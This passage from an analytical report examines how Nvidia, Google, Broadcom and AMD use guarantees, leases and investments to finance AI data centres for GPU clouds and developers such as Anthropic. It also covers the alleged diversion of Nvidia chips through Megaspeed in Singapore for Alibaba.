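The price is $16.3 million per megawatt-year. Anthropic's contract with Volta, announced the same month for the same generation of chips, costs $12.5–13.8 million. Electricity explains little of the gap. In Norway, at $44 per megawatt-hour, a megawatt used all year costs about $0.4 million. Even if gas power in West Virginia cost $100 per megawatt-hour, the difference would be only about $0.5 million. Anthropic may be paying more for a larger site in the United States, where it can connect more chips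 in one place. Nscale may also have had more bargaining power than Volta, which was seven months old.

Nscale still had a financing problem after signing the contract. Huang told analysts that a gigawatt of data centre now costs about $60 billion, which implies nearly $28 billion for 460 megawatts. Nscale has to spend most of this before Anthropic uses the site. It can offer the contract to lenders as collateral, but the contract is worth little to them if the campus isn't finished, and some lenders have also been wary of Anthropic's credit.

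In October Nvidia was in talks to guarantee billions of dollars of this debt, according to The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Backstop a Cloud Provider’s $45 Billion Anthropic Project*. The companies had not signed, and the terms could still change. If the guarantee lowered Nscale's interest rate from Volta's 11% to 7.25%, the middle of CoreWeave's range, Nscale would save $750 million in the first year on $20 billion of debt. If Nscale could have borrowed without the guarantee, that is the most it should be willing to pay Nvidia each year, in fees or revenue. If lenders would have refused, the guarantee is worth much more. Nvidia would also receive about $18 billion for the chips, based on its own estimate of revenue per gigawatt.

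### The $500 billion pledge

Nvidia cannot guarantee the whole industry's debt, so it has tried to get large investors to lend against its chips with only partial support from Nvidia. On August 10, 2026, it announced plans with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to mobilise more than $500 billion. Competition with Broadcom seems to have hurried the announcement. In June, Apollo and Blackstone had helped Broadcom secure $35 billion of chip financing for Anthropic. People close to the situation told Mint that Huang was irate, called several Wall Street leaders to California and demanded something bigger.

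The $500 billion is a target for outside money over an unspecified number of years. Nvidia says it is not Nvidia revenue or a single fund, and that no one customer has a claim on it. *THE CONTINUITY STACK* (Perera, 2026) reports that the agreements were memorandums of understanding, so the parties still had to negotiate the final contracts. Every project would also need its own customer, site, power and loan.

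Perera reports that Nvidia may support the residual value of the equipment (what used chips are worth when a loan ends or a borrower fails) for up to 25% of a project. On a $1 billion project, Nvidia would cover at most $250 million of any shortfall. This only partly addresses lenders' doubts about how fast chips lose value. If lenders expected to sell the chips for $600 million but got $200 million, they would still lose $150 million after Nvidia paid its $250 million.

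### Tracing the $170 billion

In October 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* counted as much as $164.5 billion in Nvidia guarantees and other commitments. Nvidia had also invested or agreed to invest more than $7 billion directly in AI clouds. Nvidia's disclosures for the July quarter account for almost all of the $164.5 billion.

| Commitment | Maximum, $ billion | Who benefits |
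|---|---|---|
| Lease guarantee for the Ohio campus | 105.0 | OpenAI and the developer SB Energy |
| Promises to rent capacity from GPU clouds | 36.0 | Companies in the July programme |
| Leases on data centres | about 20 | Probably Lambda and other users of the Texas site |
| Guarantees of GPU clouds' leases | 3.5 | Several GPU clouds |
| **Total** | **164.5** | |

The $20 billion for leases comes from Parekh's summary of the article. Hut 8's $19.6 billion would account for nearly all of it. The $3.5 billion and the Ohio guarantee come from Kress's commentary, as quoted by Jon Peddie Research.

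Almost two-thirds of the total therefore supports one AI developer, OpenAI. The Ohio guarantee covers defined parts of OpenAI's lease and power payments for 4.25 gigawatts over 20 years. It takes effect in stages as nine data centres come into service, from 2028 at the earliest, and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. It ends early if OpenAI gets a good enough credit rating. In return, the campus will house only Nvidia's computing systems. At $40 billion per gigawatt, filling the campus once would bring Nvidia $170 billion in revenue, so the gross profit from one generation of chips would again exceed the most Nvidia could have to pay under the guarantee.

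The remaining $59.5 billion is closer to what the headline describes, but it is still a maximum. Nvidia would owe the full $36 billion only if the cloud providers delivered every promised GPU and never found another customer for any of them, and it would get to use the chips in exchange.

Hudson Labs, which compares companies' filings, lists another $29 billion of agreements by Nvidia to buy cloud services, up from $13.7 billion a year earlier. That sum doesn't fit into The Information's total. It may cover computing for Nvidia's own research, including leasebacks like the one with Lambda.

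The maximum for all guarantees had risen to $118 billion by the end of October, according to Tom's Hardware. Excluding Ohio, guarantees therefore rose from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion in three months, while promises to rent capacity fell by $4 billion. Kress had said in August that Nvidia would support the credit of a second, unnamed AI developer for nearly 2 gigawatts, which may explain part of the increase.

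The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) gives a larger total of $581 billion, but it includes the $279 billion that Nvidia had promised to pay its own suppliers as of the end of July. Those orders could leave Nvidia with unsold parts, but they don't help its customers borrow.

### Is the money going in a circle?

Critics call these arrangements circular finance. Nvidia gives a customer money or credit, the customer buys Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia reports the sale as revenue. Lambda is the clearest case, because Nvidia has been its supplier, shareholder and largest customer, and now holds the lease on a site Lambda will use. Nvidia and Microsoft have agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic will pay Lambda, and Lambda pays Nvidia for chips. Adding up the announced values of such deals can count the same dollar several times.

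Kress raised the charge herself on the August call and rejected it. She argued that the AI developers have proven technology and fast-growing demand, and that Nvidia can move its chips to other customers if one fails. She also said that Nvidia makes no loans to the GPU clouds and that independent lenders judge each project on its merits. This last point is weaker than it sounds, because those merits include Nvidia's guarantee, and a lender who is sure that Nvidia will pay has less reason to check whether anyone else will.

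Perera proposes a better test, which is whether the businesses, consumers and governments that use AI services spend enough on them. They spent a lot in 2026. Financial Express puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $65 billion at the end of July, up from $47 billion in the spring. Rents for old chips were also rising, which would be hard to explain if Nvidia's support were the main source of demand. But Anthropic's contract with Nscale doesn't begin until late 2027, and Nvidia's Texas lease runs for 15 years, so current revenue doesn't show whether the later payments will be affordable.

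The argument that chips can be moved to other customers holds if one company fails during a shortage, because another developer would probably take Lambda's machines within weeks. It doesn't hold if demand drops across the industry, because the other developers would also have too many chips. Kress's further point, that the commitments would not all fall due at once, would still apply.

Nvidia could afford the payments. Spread evenly over their terms, the promises to rent capacity cost at most about $5.3 billion a year, the Ohio guarantee $5.3 billion and the Texas leases $1.3 billion. The total is roughly $12 billion a year, excluding the smaller guarantees, whose terms are unknown. Nvidia's net income was $65.3 billion in the quarter to October.

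Lost chip sales would hurt Nvidia much more. Kress expects about a quarter of Nvidia's business next year to come from AI developers that it supports with its balance sheet. That would be roughly $185 billion of revenue, based on Nvidia's November forecasts. If those developers stopped buying during the shortage, Nvidia could probably sell the chips to hyperscalers instead, but if the shortage had already ended, it would have to find other buyers while also paying for idle capacity.

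The criticism of Nvidia's payment terms is weaker. In the July quarter its customers took an average of 60 days to pay, up from 45, and owed it $63 billion. Tunguz sees this as Nvidia funding smaller buyers, whose purchases are making up for slower growth at the hyperscalers. Kress attributed it to large purchases by certain investment-grade customers, and most GPU clouds are not investment grade.

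Outside lenders may have more to lose than Nvidia, which will already have received the full price of the chips. Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel — and risk* (2026) warned in August that debt partly backed by Nvidia could add to the risks of the AI boom. If Nvidia covers losses of up to 25% of a project's cost, lenders bear any losses beyond that, and with that backing they might lend to projects they would otherwise have refused.

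## Google, Broadcom and AMD: how rival chips are placed

Google was using its credit to find buildings for its chips well before Nvidia announced its programme for GPU clouds. In August 2025 it guaranteed part of the rent on a data centre in New York State that will house TPUs (tensor processing units), the accelerators Google designs with the chip company Broadcom. The tenant is Fluidstack, a GPU cloud founded in Oxford, and the developer using the chips is Anthropic. Fluidstack had revenue of only $66.2 million in 2024, according to The Next Web's *FluidStack is in talks to raise $1B at an $18B valuation* (2026).

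### How Google's guarantee helps a landlord borrow

Epoch AI describes the same arrangement at five sites. A developer that already has land, permits and a power connection sets up a separate company for the project. That company borrows the money for construction and leases the finished building to Fluidstack, which rents it to Anthropic. The company repays its lenders from Fluidstack's rent, and if Fluidstack stops paying, Google covers some or all of the loss.

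One of the developers is Hut 8, which also owns the Texas site that Nvidia reportedly leases. Hut 8 is building 245 megawatts for Fluidstack at River Bend in Louisiana. Its lawyers at King & Spalding value the 15-year lease at $7.0 billion, or $467 million a year ($1.9 million per megawatt). A year's rent is seven times Fluidstack's 2024 revenue, so lenders could hardly have relied on Fluidstack alone. According to Hut 8's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2025), Google guarantees all of the rent and certain other obligations.

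In April 2026 Hut 8 sold $3.25 billion of notes for the project at 6.192% interest (Hut 8, 2026). Two rating agencies gave them BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating. The notes covered 95% of the project's cost, according to the law firm Milbank (2026), and Hut 8 took back about $184 million that it had already spent. Equal repayments over the 15-year lease would come to about $340 million a year. That would leave Hut 8 about $130 million a year of the average rent, before tax, on roughly $170 million of its own money. Much of the surplus at River Bend therefore seems to go to Hut 8, which had the power connection.

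A landlord does about as well from TPUs as from Nvidia's chips. Hut 8's Texas site, which Nvidia leases, has an average rent of $1.9 million per megawatt-year, the same as River Bend, which has Google's guarantee. When Hut 8 borrowed $4.25 billion for the Texas site in June, the interest margin was only 0.2 percentage points lower than at River Bend. Lenders seem to have valued Google's guarantee almost as highly as Nvidia's lease.

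The guarantee at the New York site, Lake Mariner, is narrower. Fluidstack will pay TeraWulf, which owns the site, $6.7 billion over ten years, and Google covers $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations, according to Paul, Weiss, a law firm that advised TeraWulf. The guarantee for each building takes effect only when its lease begins, so TeraWulf bears the risk of construction delays. If Fluidstack then defaults, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. TeraWulf's project pays 7.75% on its $3.2 billion of debt, and would save about $50 million a year at River Bend's rate.

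For this guarantee, Google received rights to acquire 73 million TeraWulf shares, about 14% of the company, according to the crypto news site ForkLog. Each $10 rise in TeraWulf's share price adds $730 million to the value of those shares. Google pays under the guarantee only if Fluidstack defaults. Hut 8 mentioned no fee or shares for Google in the body of its River Bend filing.

### What Fluidstack does for Anthropic

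In November 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced that it would invest $50 billion in data centres built with Fluidstack, starting in Texas and New York. Most of that money will not become Fluidstack's revenue, because other companies own the chips and most of the buildings. Epoch AI's figures show $15.2 billion of debt for the five buildings and $34.5 billion for the TPUs, which together nearly equal the $50 billion. Fluidstack rents the buildings, including two in which it has a share, helps to install and run the equipment, and supplies the capacity to Anthropic.

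Fluidstack's fee is undisclosed. If the rent at all five sites is close to that at River Bend and Lake Mariner, Fluidstack will owe about $2.6 billion a year for 1,428 megawatts. A 10% mark-up on that rent would bring in $260 million a year before staff and other costs.

Fluidstack raised $830 million at a valuation of $7.5 billion in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI data center builder Fluidstack raises $830M at $7.5B valuation* (2026). In April it had been discussing a valuation of $18 billion. The lower figure may have been agreed earlier, because the research firm Sacra had already linked a $7.5 billion valuation to talks in which Google would invest about $100 million. Sacra connects those talks to Google's wider effort to place TPUs through outside data-centre companies. Google was therefore considering owning part of an intermediary whose obligations it also guarantees, as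 Nvidia has done with several GPU clouds.

Fluidstack may find its position hard to keep, because it needs Google's credit to sign the leases and Anthropic's business to pay for them, and both companies can deal with landlords themselves. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) lists a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a TeraWulf campus in Kentucky among Anthropic's commitments. Forkast reports that Google is guaranteeing billions of dollars of lease and power payments for another Texas project, led by the developer Nexus, in case Anthropic defaults. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports, citing Anthropic's share prospectus, that the company also plans to set up its own data centres. Fluidstack would then have to justify its fee by its experience and speed.

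### Broadcom's financing replaces the GPU cloud as owner

On June 9, 2026, Broadcom (2026) announced $35 billion of financing from the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone for more than a gigawatt of Anthropic's computing capacity. A new company called AI XPV borrows most of the money, buys the equipment, including the TPUs that go into Fluidstack's buildings, and leases it to Anthropic for five years.

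AI XPV owns the chips instead of a GPU cloud such as Volta. It exists only to hold the chips, the lease and the debt, and Fluidstack provides the building. Google's own cloud, which usually owns the TPUs that other companies use, isn't involved in this part of the chain either. Anthropic avoids paying a GPU cloud's profit on the hardware, but it must pay rent for five years even if it no longer wants the machines.

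The debt has three parts, with rates reported by Quartz (2026) and Epoch AI. The safest $6 billion pays one percentage point more than US government debt, the next $24 billion pays 5.75%, and the last $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips, and it then makes up what is still owed on the first two parts. Quartz describes this as covering the full balance, which would be up to $30 billion, but Broadcom reported a maximum of $29 billion, according to *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* by Cape Fear Advisors. The difference may not matter much, because lenders release the money in about 16 stages and Anthropic's rent may repay some of it before the last.

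If government debt yields 4%, the average interest rate on the whole sum is about 6%. Volta's investors required more than 11%. Repaying $34.5 billion in equal payments over five years would cost $8.2 billion a year at 6% and $9.3 billion at 11%, so the lower rate saves about $1.1 billion a year. Broadcom's credit explains only part of the saving, because lenders had become more cautious by October, when Volta borrowed.

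A $63 billion deal announced in late October protects lenders less. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which summarises a Fortune report, says that if Anthropic defaults, Broadcom will pay the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and the equipment's sale price. With $1 billion outstanding and equipment that sold for $200 million, Broadcom would pay $525 million and lenders would lose $275 million. Under Nvidia's plan to cover up to 25% of a project's cost, lenders to a $1 billion project could lose $550 million in the same case. Broadcom may have to promise more because fewer companies can use TPUs, which makes them harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's chips, according to Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA.

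Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash rent under a separate lease. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which is added to the debt every quarter. The rate rises to 13% if Anthropic breaches certain conditions. If $1 billion of rent were deferred for three years, the debt would grow to $1.31 billion at 9% or $1.47 billion at 13%. After such a breach, the notes could also convert into Anthropic shares at 85% of the market price, so $1 billion of debt would buy shares worth $1.18 billion.

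Anthropic does not expect to issue any of these notes before it lists its shares. It warns in its prospectus that Broadcom's roles as supplier and financier create potential conflicts of interest, according to Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*. Certain defaults could make much of the lease debt due immediately and, at the same time, restrict Anthropic's use of the notes to pay it.

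### AMD and TensorWave

AMD's relationship with TensorWave is closer to Nvidia's with its GPU clouds. TensorWave, a Las Vegas company founded in 2023, rents empty data-centre buildings, fills them with AMD chips and sells the computing time. AMD and the hedge fund Magnetar led its latest funding round, which raised $350 million at a valuation of $1.55 billion, according to Mint. About a year earlier, the two had led a $100 million round that valued it at around $400 million.

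Darrick Horton, TensorWave's co-founder and chief executive, refuses to buy from Nvidia because he thinks it controls too much of the market. He said of buying from monopolies, "You don't have a lot of leverage." But TensorWave has given up some leverage by buying all its chips from AMD, which is also a leading shareholder. AMD probably needs TensorWave more than Nvidia needs any one GPU cloud. TensorWave has spent the past year helping to improve ROCm, AMD's software for programming its chips, which users had criticised as unreliable. Horton now calls it nearly "plug-and-play".

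TensorWave has leased 500 megawatts, most of it still under construction, and will need far more money to fill that space. Anthropic's agreement to buy AMD chips gives a rough idea of the cost. Anthropic expects to pay more than $20 billion if it takes all of the initial capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If the initial capacity is the first gigawatt, equipment for 500 megawatts would cost at least $10 billion. TensorWave would have to find $2–3 billion of that itself if lenders financed 70–80%.

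AMD could make such borrowing easier by promising to rent unsold capacity, as Nvidia does. Mint mentions no such promise in its account of the funding round, so it is unclear who would pay for TensorWave's machines if they stood idle.

AMD also sells directly to the largest developers. AMD (2026) announced in July that Anthropic would install up to 2 gigawatts of AMD chips, starting in the first half of 2027, and that AMD would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Part of the investment depends on the equipment going into service. AMD has made similar deals with Meta and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic will deploy 2 gigawatts of AMD GPUs for Claude*. These buyers need GPU clouds less because they can place orders large enough for AMD to deal with them directly.

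### What each chip maker gives and gets

| Chip maker | Credit it provides | Who finds the customer | What it gets besides chip sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Guarantees of Fluidstack's rent | Anthropic is already a customer | Rights to about 14% of TeraWulf |
| Broadcom | Up to $29 billion for the June deal and about $43 billion for October's | Anthropic is already a customer | Interest on any notes, and possibly Anthropic shares |
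| AMD | None reported for TensorWave | TensorWave | Shares in TensorWave and help with software |
| Nvidia | Leases, lease guarantees and promises to rent capacity | Usually the GPU cloud | Shares in some clouds and part of their revenue |

Nvidia's rivals also favour particular intermediaries, but the intermediaries differ in how freely they can choose customers. A GPU cloud with Nvidia's support can look for the customer who pays most, and TensorWave can do the same with AMD's chips. Google and Broadcom, however, are supporting capacity that Anthropic has already agreed to use. Fluidstack cannot offer that capacity to a higher bidder, so a shortage raises its margin less.

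### Do rival chips hold down the price of Nvidia's?

Anthropic blacked out the TPU prices in the contracts it published, but the June financing allows a rough estimate. The yearly repayments of $8.2 billion come to $8.2 million per megawatt if the equipment uses one gigawatt, or $5.7 million if it fills all 1,428 megawatts of the Fluidstack sites. Adding running costs at CoreWeave's level, about $3.9 million per megawatt including rent and electricity, gives about $10–12 million per megawatt-year, before Fluidstack's fee.

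Anthropic agreed to pay Volta $13.8 million and Nscale $16.3 million per megawatt of computing power from Nvidia's chips. TPUs therefore look cheaper, but the TPU estimate leaves out any return for AI XPV's shareholders, and a megawatt of TPUs may do more or less work than a megawatt of Nvidia's chips.

Anthropic signed with Volta and Nscale two months later, which suggests that it could not get as many TPUs as it wanted at that price. TPUs depend on the same TSMC production lines as Nvidia's chips, and much of the TPU capacity Anthropic has ordered arrives only from 2027. AMD's chips don't seem to be putting much pressure on prices either. Horton says of TensorWave's data centres, "As many data centers as we can sign, we can sell instantly." A company in that position has no need to undercut GPU clouds that use Nvidia's chips. Smaller developers have even less bargaining power, because many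 have written their software for Nvidia's chips and cannot arrange a five-year TPU lease.

Nvidia's $500 billion response to the Broadcom deal suggests that competition between chip makers has so far affected credit more than rents. While chips are scarce, a GPU cloud can keep what it saves through cheaper loans instead of passing it on to customers.

The effect on rents could be much larger when the shortage ends. Anthropic can't leave its TPU leases unless there is a default, but according to Tom's Hardware, most of Anthropic's Nvidia capacity is easier to give up. If Anthropic then had more computing power than it needed, it would probably drop some of the Nvidia capacity first, even if the TPUs were no better. The companies renting out those Nvidia chips would have to cut their prices or find other customers.

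## Megaspeed and Alibaba: preferred access in Southeast Asia

Alibaba, the Chinese internet company and a large AI developer, could afford Nvidia's best chips, but American export controls have stopped it from buying them since 2022. It instead rented many of them from Megaspeed, a GPU cloud in Singapore that became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia within about two years. For much of that time, American law let Chinese companies rent chips in other countries.

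American authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed also moved chips into China, which would have been illegal without a licence. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

### How Megaspeed became an Nvidia partner

The company began in 2015 as a Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. In March 2023 a company controlled by Alice Huang took it over, and it became Megaspeed, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. That November she sold it to Swiftdata, a newly registered Singapore company. Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner four days later, according to Thairath Online's summary of a Bloomberg investigation.

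Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, about 800 times as much. Crypto News Navigator puts the number of GPUs at 136,000, based on Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, or an average of about $34,000 each.

Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia* reports that an Nvidia spokesman told The New York Times in October 2025 that Megaspeed belonged entirely to a company based outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. Even on paper, that company had owned Megaspeed for only four days when Megaspeed became an Nvidia partner, so Nvidia had presumably done most of its checks while Megaspeed still belonged to Alice Huang.

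The company register also did not reliably show who ran Megaspeed. Alice Huang formally stopped being a director in November 2023, but Singapore's home affairs ministry says she was chief executive, chairperson and a key controller when police began investigating in February 2025. The police later gave her a stern warning for playing down her role. The Washington research group C4ADS (2026) found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

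Nvidia had a clear commercial reason to want a company like Megaspeed, because Alibaba was a major buyer of its A100 chip before the export controls. Nvidia's sales staff introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang in 2022, before the controls took effect, and once they did, suggested that Alibaba rent through Megaspeed. This account comes from unnamed sources of The Information, retold in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia linked Alibaba to Alice Huang*. One of the sources said Nvidia had introduced Alibaba to other companies too.

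GPU clouds usually have to find their own customers, but The Information's sources say Nvidia introduced Megaspeed to Alibaba, which became Megaspeed's most important customer. The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* cites a Financial Times report that Megaspeed then used its relationship with Alibaba to win partner status. In a reply quoted in IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA Introduced Alibaba to Alleged Chinese Spy Alice Huang* (2026), Nvidia did not directly address the introductions but said it works across the industry to comply with changing rules on cloud services.

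### Alibaba pays first

Alibaba dealt with Megaspeed through Apex Enterprise Solutions, a subsidiary it registered in Singapore in July 2023. The two signed a service agreement on January 8, 2024. On June 18, Megaspeed received a prepayment of up to $474 million, 83 times the cash it had held at the end of 2023. In return, it pledged shares in Speedmatrix, its Malaysian subsidiary. These details come from Singapore company filings described in *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling*, a Bloomberg report published by Hindustan Times.

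The imports began on June 12, six days before the prepayment, when Indonesian customs recorded 60 servers with H200 chips. Another 30 servers, with H800 chips, entered Malaysia on June 21. A supplier may have relied on the agreement with Alibaba when it shipped the first servers, or Megaspeed may have had other money. Megaspeed has never said how it paid for its purchases.

A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the prepayment worked as a deposit and was standard practice, because GPU clouds typically wait for a guaranteed user before they buy chips. Prepayment is common, and Nebius also relies on it, but Nebius already has a large business, while Megaspeed had almost nothing except its partner status and its customer.

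Apex's prepayments to Megaspeed and other companies in Southeast Asia eventually reached about $4.2 billion, according to a source quoted by The Business Times. The split between the companies is unknown. If Megaspeed had received all of the money, it would have covered about 91% of the cost of the hardware Megaspeed is known to have imported.

Apex also took collateral. Speedmatrix reportedly pledged its entire business, which had assets of about $2.1 billion at the end of 2024. CoreWeave borrows against its chips from outside lenders, whereas Megaspeed's customer seems to have done much of the lending. The customer took the risk that Megaspeed would fail to deliver, and had first claim on at least some of the machines if that happened.

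### What the contract records show

Reuters reviewed 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, totalling $13.3 billion. They include equipment orders, customer deposits, data-centre agreements and loans, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*.

The $13.3 billion is therefore neither Megaspeed's revenue nor its spending. When a customer pays a deposit and Megaspeed uses it to order servers, the same money can be counted twice in the total. Some entries amend earlier contracts and may repeat their amounts. Reuters could not tell which contracts Megaspeed fulfilled. The records don't identify who ultimately used the computing power or show hardware reaching China.

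Some of the entries do give both a price and a quantity:

| Entry | Amount | Number | Per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable deposit from Apex | $2.12 billion | 615 systems | $3.45 million |
| Apex order for Blackwell systems | $1.52 billion | 440 systems | $3.45 million |
| GB300 modules | $804 million | 249 modules | $3.23 million |
| The same modules with $136 million of components | $940 million | 249 modules | $3.78 million |

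At these prices, each system or module is probably a whole cabinet of 72 GPUs. Aivres, a California server maker that also supplied Megaspeed, charged a similar price when it sold 32 GB200 cabinets to an Indonesian telecoms company for about $100 million, or $3.1 million each, according to PC Gamer's *The WSJ says it's tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips ended up*. If each unit is a 72-GPU cabinet, Apex's deposit comes to about $47,900 per GPU, and the GB300 hardware with its components to about $52,400.

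The deposit would then cover about 91% of the price of a GB300 cabinet with components, or slightly more than the whole price without them. A deposit meant only to protect against missed rent would normally be much smaller. Apex appears to have paid for the machines before it used them, which would explain how a company with so little cash could order billions of dollars' worth of hardware.

The match could still be a coincidence. The 615 systems may be a different model from the 249 modules, and the deposit may have covered other costs. Both Apex entries amend the same agreement, so some of the 440 systems may also be among the 615. If the two entries are separate and Apex paid both amounts, they and the first prepayment of $474 million total $4.11 billion. Apex reportedly paid $4.2 billion in total, but some of that went to other companies, so the three sums can't all have gone to Megaspeed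 unless the others received very little.

Without this customer money, Megaspeed would have had to pay about $233 million in first-year interest to borrow the same $2.12 billion at 11%, roughly the rate Volta's lenders required. Apex would normally expect lower rent in return for providing the money, but the rent it agreed to pay is unknown.

The records also include a 96-megawatt data-centre lease at $1.3 million per megawatt-year, or about $125 million a year. Hut 8 charges about $1.9 million per megawatt-year for its sites in Texas and Louisiana, though the leases may cover different services. If the data centre held as many GPUs per megawatt as Firmus plans for its Indonesian campus, it would hold about 45,000, and the rent would be roughly $2,750 per GPU each year, or 31 cents an hour. Five years' rent would be less than a third of the hardware's price, so Apex's money seems to have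 covered by far the largest cost.

Megaspeed's profit margin can't be calculated from the known entries without the rent Alibaba paid, the length of the contracts, the running costs and a list of the orders that Megaspeed actually delivered. The entries are consistent with Megaspeed charging a high rent because the law left Alibaba with few alternatives. They are also consistent with Alibaba using its position as financier to hold Megaspeed to a modest fee for buying and running the machines.

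### Century Litong, the related company in Shanghai

Shanghai Century Litong, another young company with links to Alice Huang, rents out servers in China. It was founded in June 2023, and by October of that year Nvidia had made it a preferred cloud partner. An investment firm linked to Alice Huang's sister and husband had earlier been a shareholder in Century Litong's original parent company, according to *Alice Huang-linked firms listed US$270 million in AI servers in China*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

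Century Litong relied on equipment leasing. Records in a Chinese central-bank registry show five leasing arrangements between May and December 2024, covering up to 512 servers with a declared value of 1.42 billion yuan (about $213 million). In one, an arm of the state aviation and defence group AVIC financed 128 servers worth $57 million and leased them to Century Litong. Lettall Electronic, which became Century Litong's sole owner in mid-2024, guaranteed such leases.

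In another arrangement, the declared value of a server with eight GPUs was up to $450,000, or about $56,000 per GPU. The equipment secures the financing, which gives borrowers a reason to declare high values, so these figures are weak evidence of what Century Litong paid. The registry doesn't show whether the servers contained chips that were illegal to export to China, or when and how they entered the country.

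The Information's estimates are far larger. According to NDTV, its sources say that Alice Huang helped move 240,000 banned chips into China and that purchases through Chinese companies came to at least $7.5 billion. Reuters found that the registry listed $270 million worth of servers and computing modules for all the companies linked to her, less than 4% of that sum. The registry lists only equipment used in financing, so the gap doesn't refute the estimate, but American investigators have announced no such finding.

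Restricted chips reached a Shanghai data-centre project tied to Alice Huang. Bloomberg found a GB300 cabinet and a GB200 server there, which two local firms had described in financing documents. One of the firms says it is a service provider to Megaspeed, and in 2024 Megaspeed showed investors a picture of the project when describing its largest data centre. But Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent the hardware there, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the GB300 cabinet, would not say who had bought it.

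### Did a personal relationship move orders?

Jensen Huang has admitted the affair and told senators he did not disclose it to Nvidia's board. He denies giving Alice Huang sensitive information and says he did not believe she was a spy, according to the Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026). Allegations that she worked for Chinese intelligence remain unproven. China calls them groundless, and in November the US attorney general said the Justice Department had reached no conclusion.

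The reports about chip orders come from people who dealt with her. In 2023 she and her husband, Kang Wei, sought investors in Shanghai for a business in Southeast Asia. They said Jensen Huang had guaranteed them deliveries of powerful chips, according to a New York Times report retold in Antena 3's *Spioana, șeful Nvidia și Alibaba*. The Information's sources say that she posted photographs of herself with Jensen Huang to establish credibility, and that she stepped in to get delayed shipments moving again.

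Most of this evidence is Alice Huang's own claims about her influence, which she had good reason to exaggerate to people whose money she wanted. The account of the delayed shipments is more direct evidence, but the head of any GPU cloud with billions of dollars on order would chase a late delivery. It is also unclear whether she did so through Jensen Huang, his sales staff or a server maker. No published document shows Jensen Huang changing the date, size or price of a Megaspeed order.

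Megaspeed might also have received its chips without any personal help. It had a large customer who paid in advance, and in October 2026 Jensen Huang told other GPU clouds that they would need such a customer to get allocations. By that standard, Megaspeed was a better candidate in 2024 than many start-ups. But Nvidia could still have favoured it over other qualified buyers.

It is also unclear whether the relationship had begun when Megaspeed became a partner. A photograph from June 2024 shows the two sitting together at a party during a trade show in Taipei. One source told The Information that Kang Wei had met Jensen Huang in the 2010s, when Kang was investing in video-game companies, so Alice Huang could have had a way to reach Jensen Huang long before she needed AI chips.

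### From the first warning to the blacklist

In September 2024 an American export-control official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia. Nvidia equipment was still in its original boxes, which made officials suspect someone might ship it elsewhere after the inspection. They had no conclusive evidence but passed their concerns to Singapore, Malaysia and Nvidia, according to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic account of The New York Times' reporting.

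Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list in June 2025, about nine months after the inspection and a month after the Commerce Department had asked for its sales records. Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia had tried to check the shipments itself, but "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes." He said Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, then stopped the sales. Huang could not recall when he had learned of the decision, according to IBTimes UK's *'I Think You Sold Out Your Country'* (2026). If Huang was protecting Megaspeed, that did not stop Nvidia's general counsel from ending the sales, but the nine-month delay is still unexplained.

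Nvidia's spokesman defended Megaspeed in October 2025, when sales to Megaspeed had been on hold for four months. He said Nvidia had visited its sites and found no evidence of diversion. He also said Megaspeed ran a small commercial cloud, an odd description of the region's largest buyer. The rest of his statement could be literally true if Nvidia had stopped selling as a precaution, but it gave the public little idea of how worried Nvidia already was.

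The "no sell" list may not have stopped deliveries immediately, because Megaspeed got its machines from server makers. NDTV reports that, according to shipping records, Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026 from suppliers including a Gigabyte subsidiary. The later shipments may have filled old orders or come from stock the server makers already held. Head Topics lists purchases from Aivres among Megaspeed's most significant transactions. Aivres has ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server company that the US government blacklisted in 2023. Nvidia now says it has no plans to sell to Aivres.

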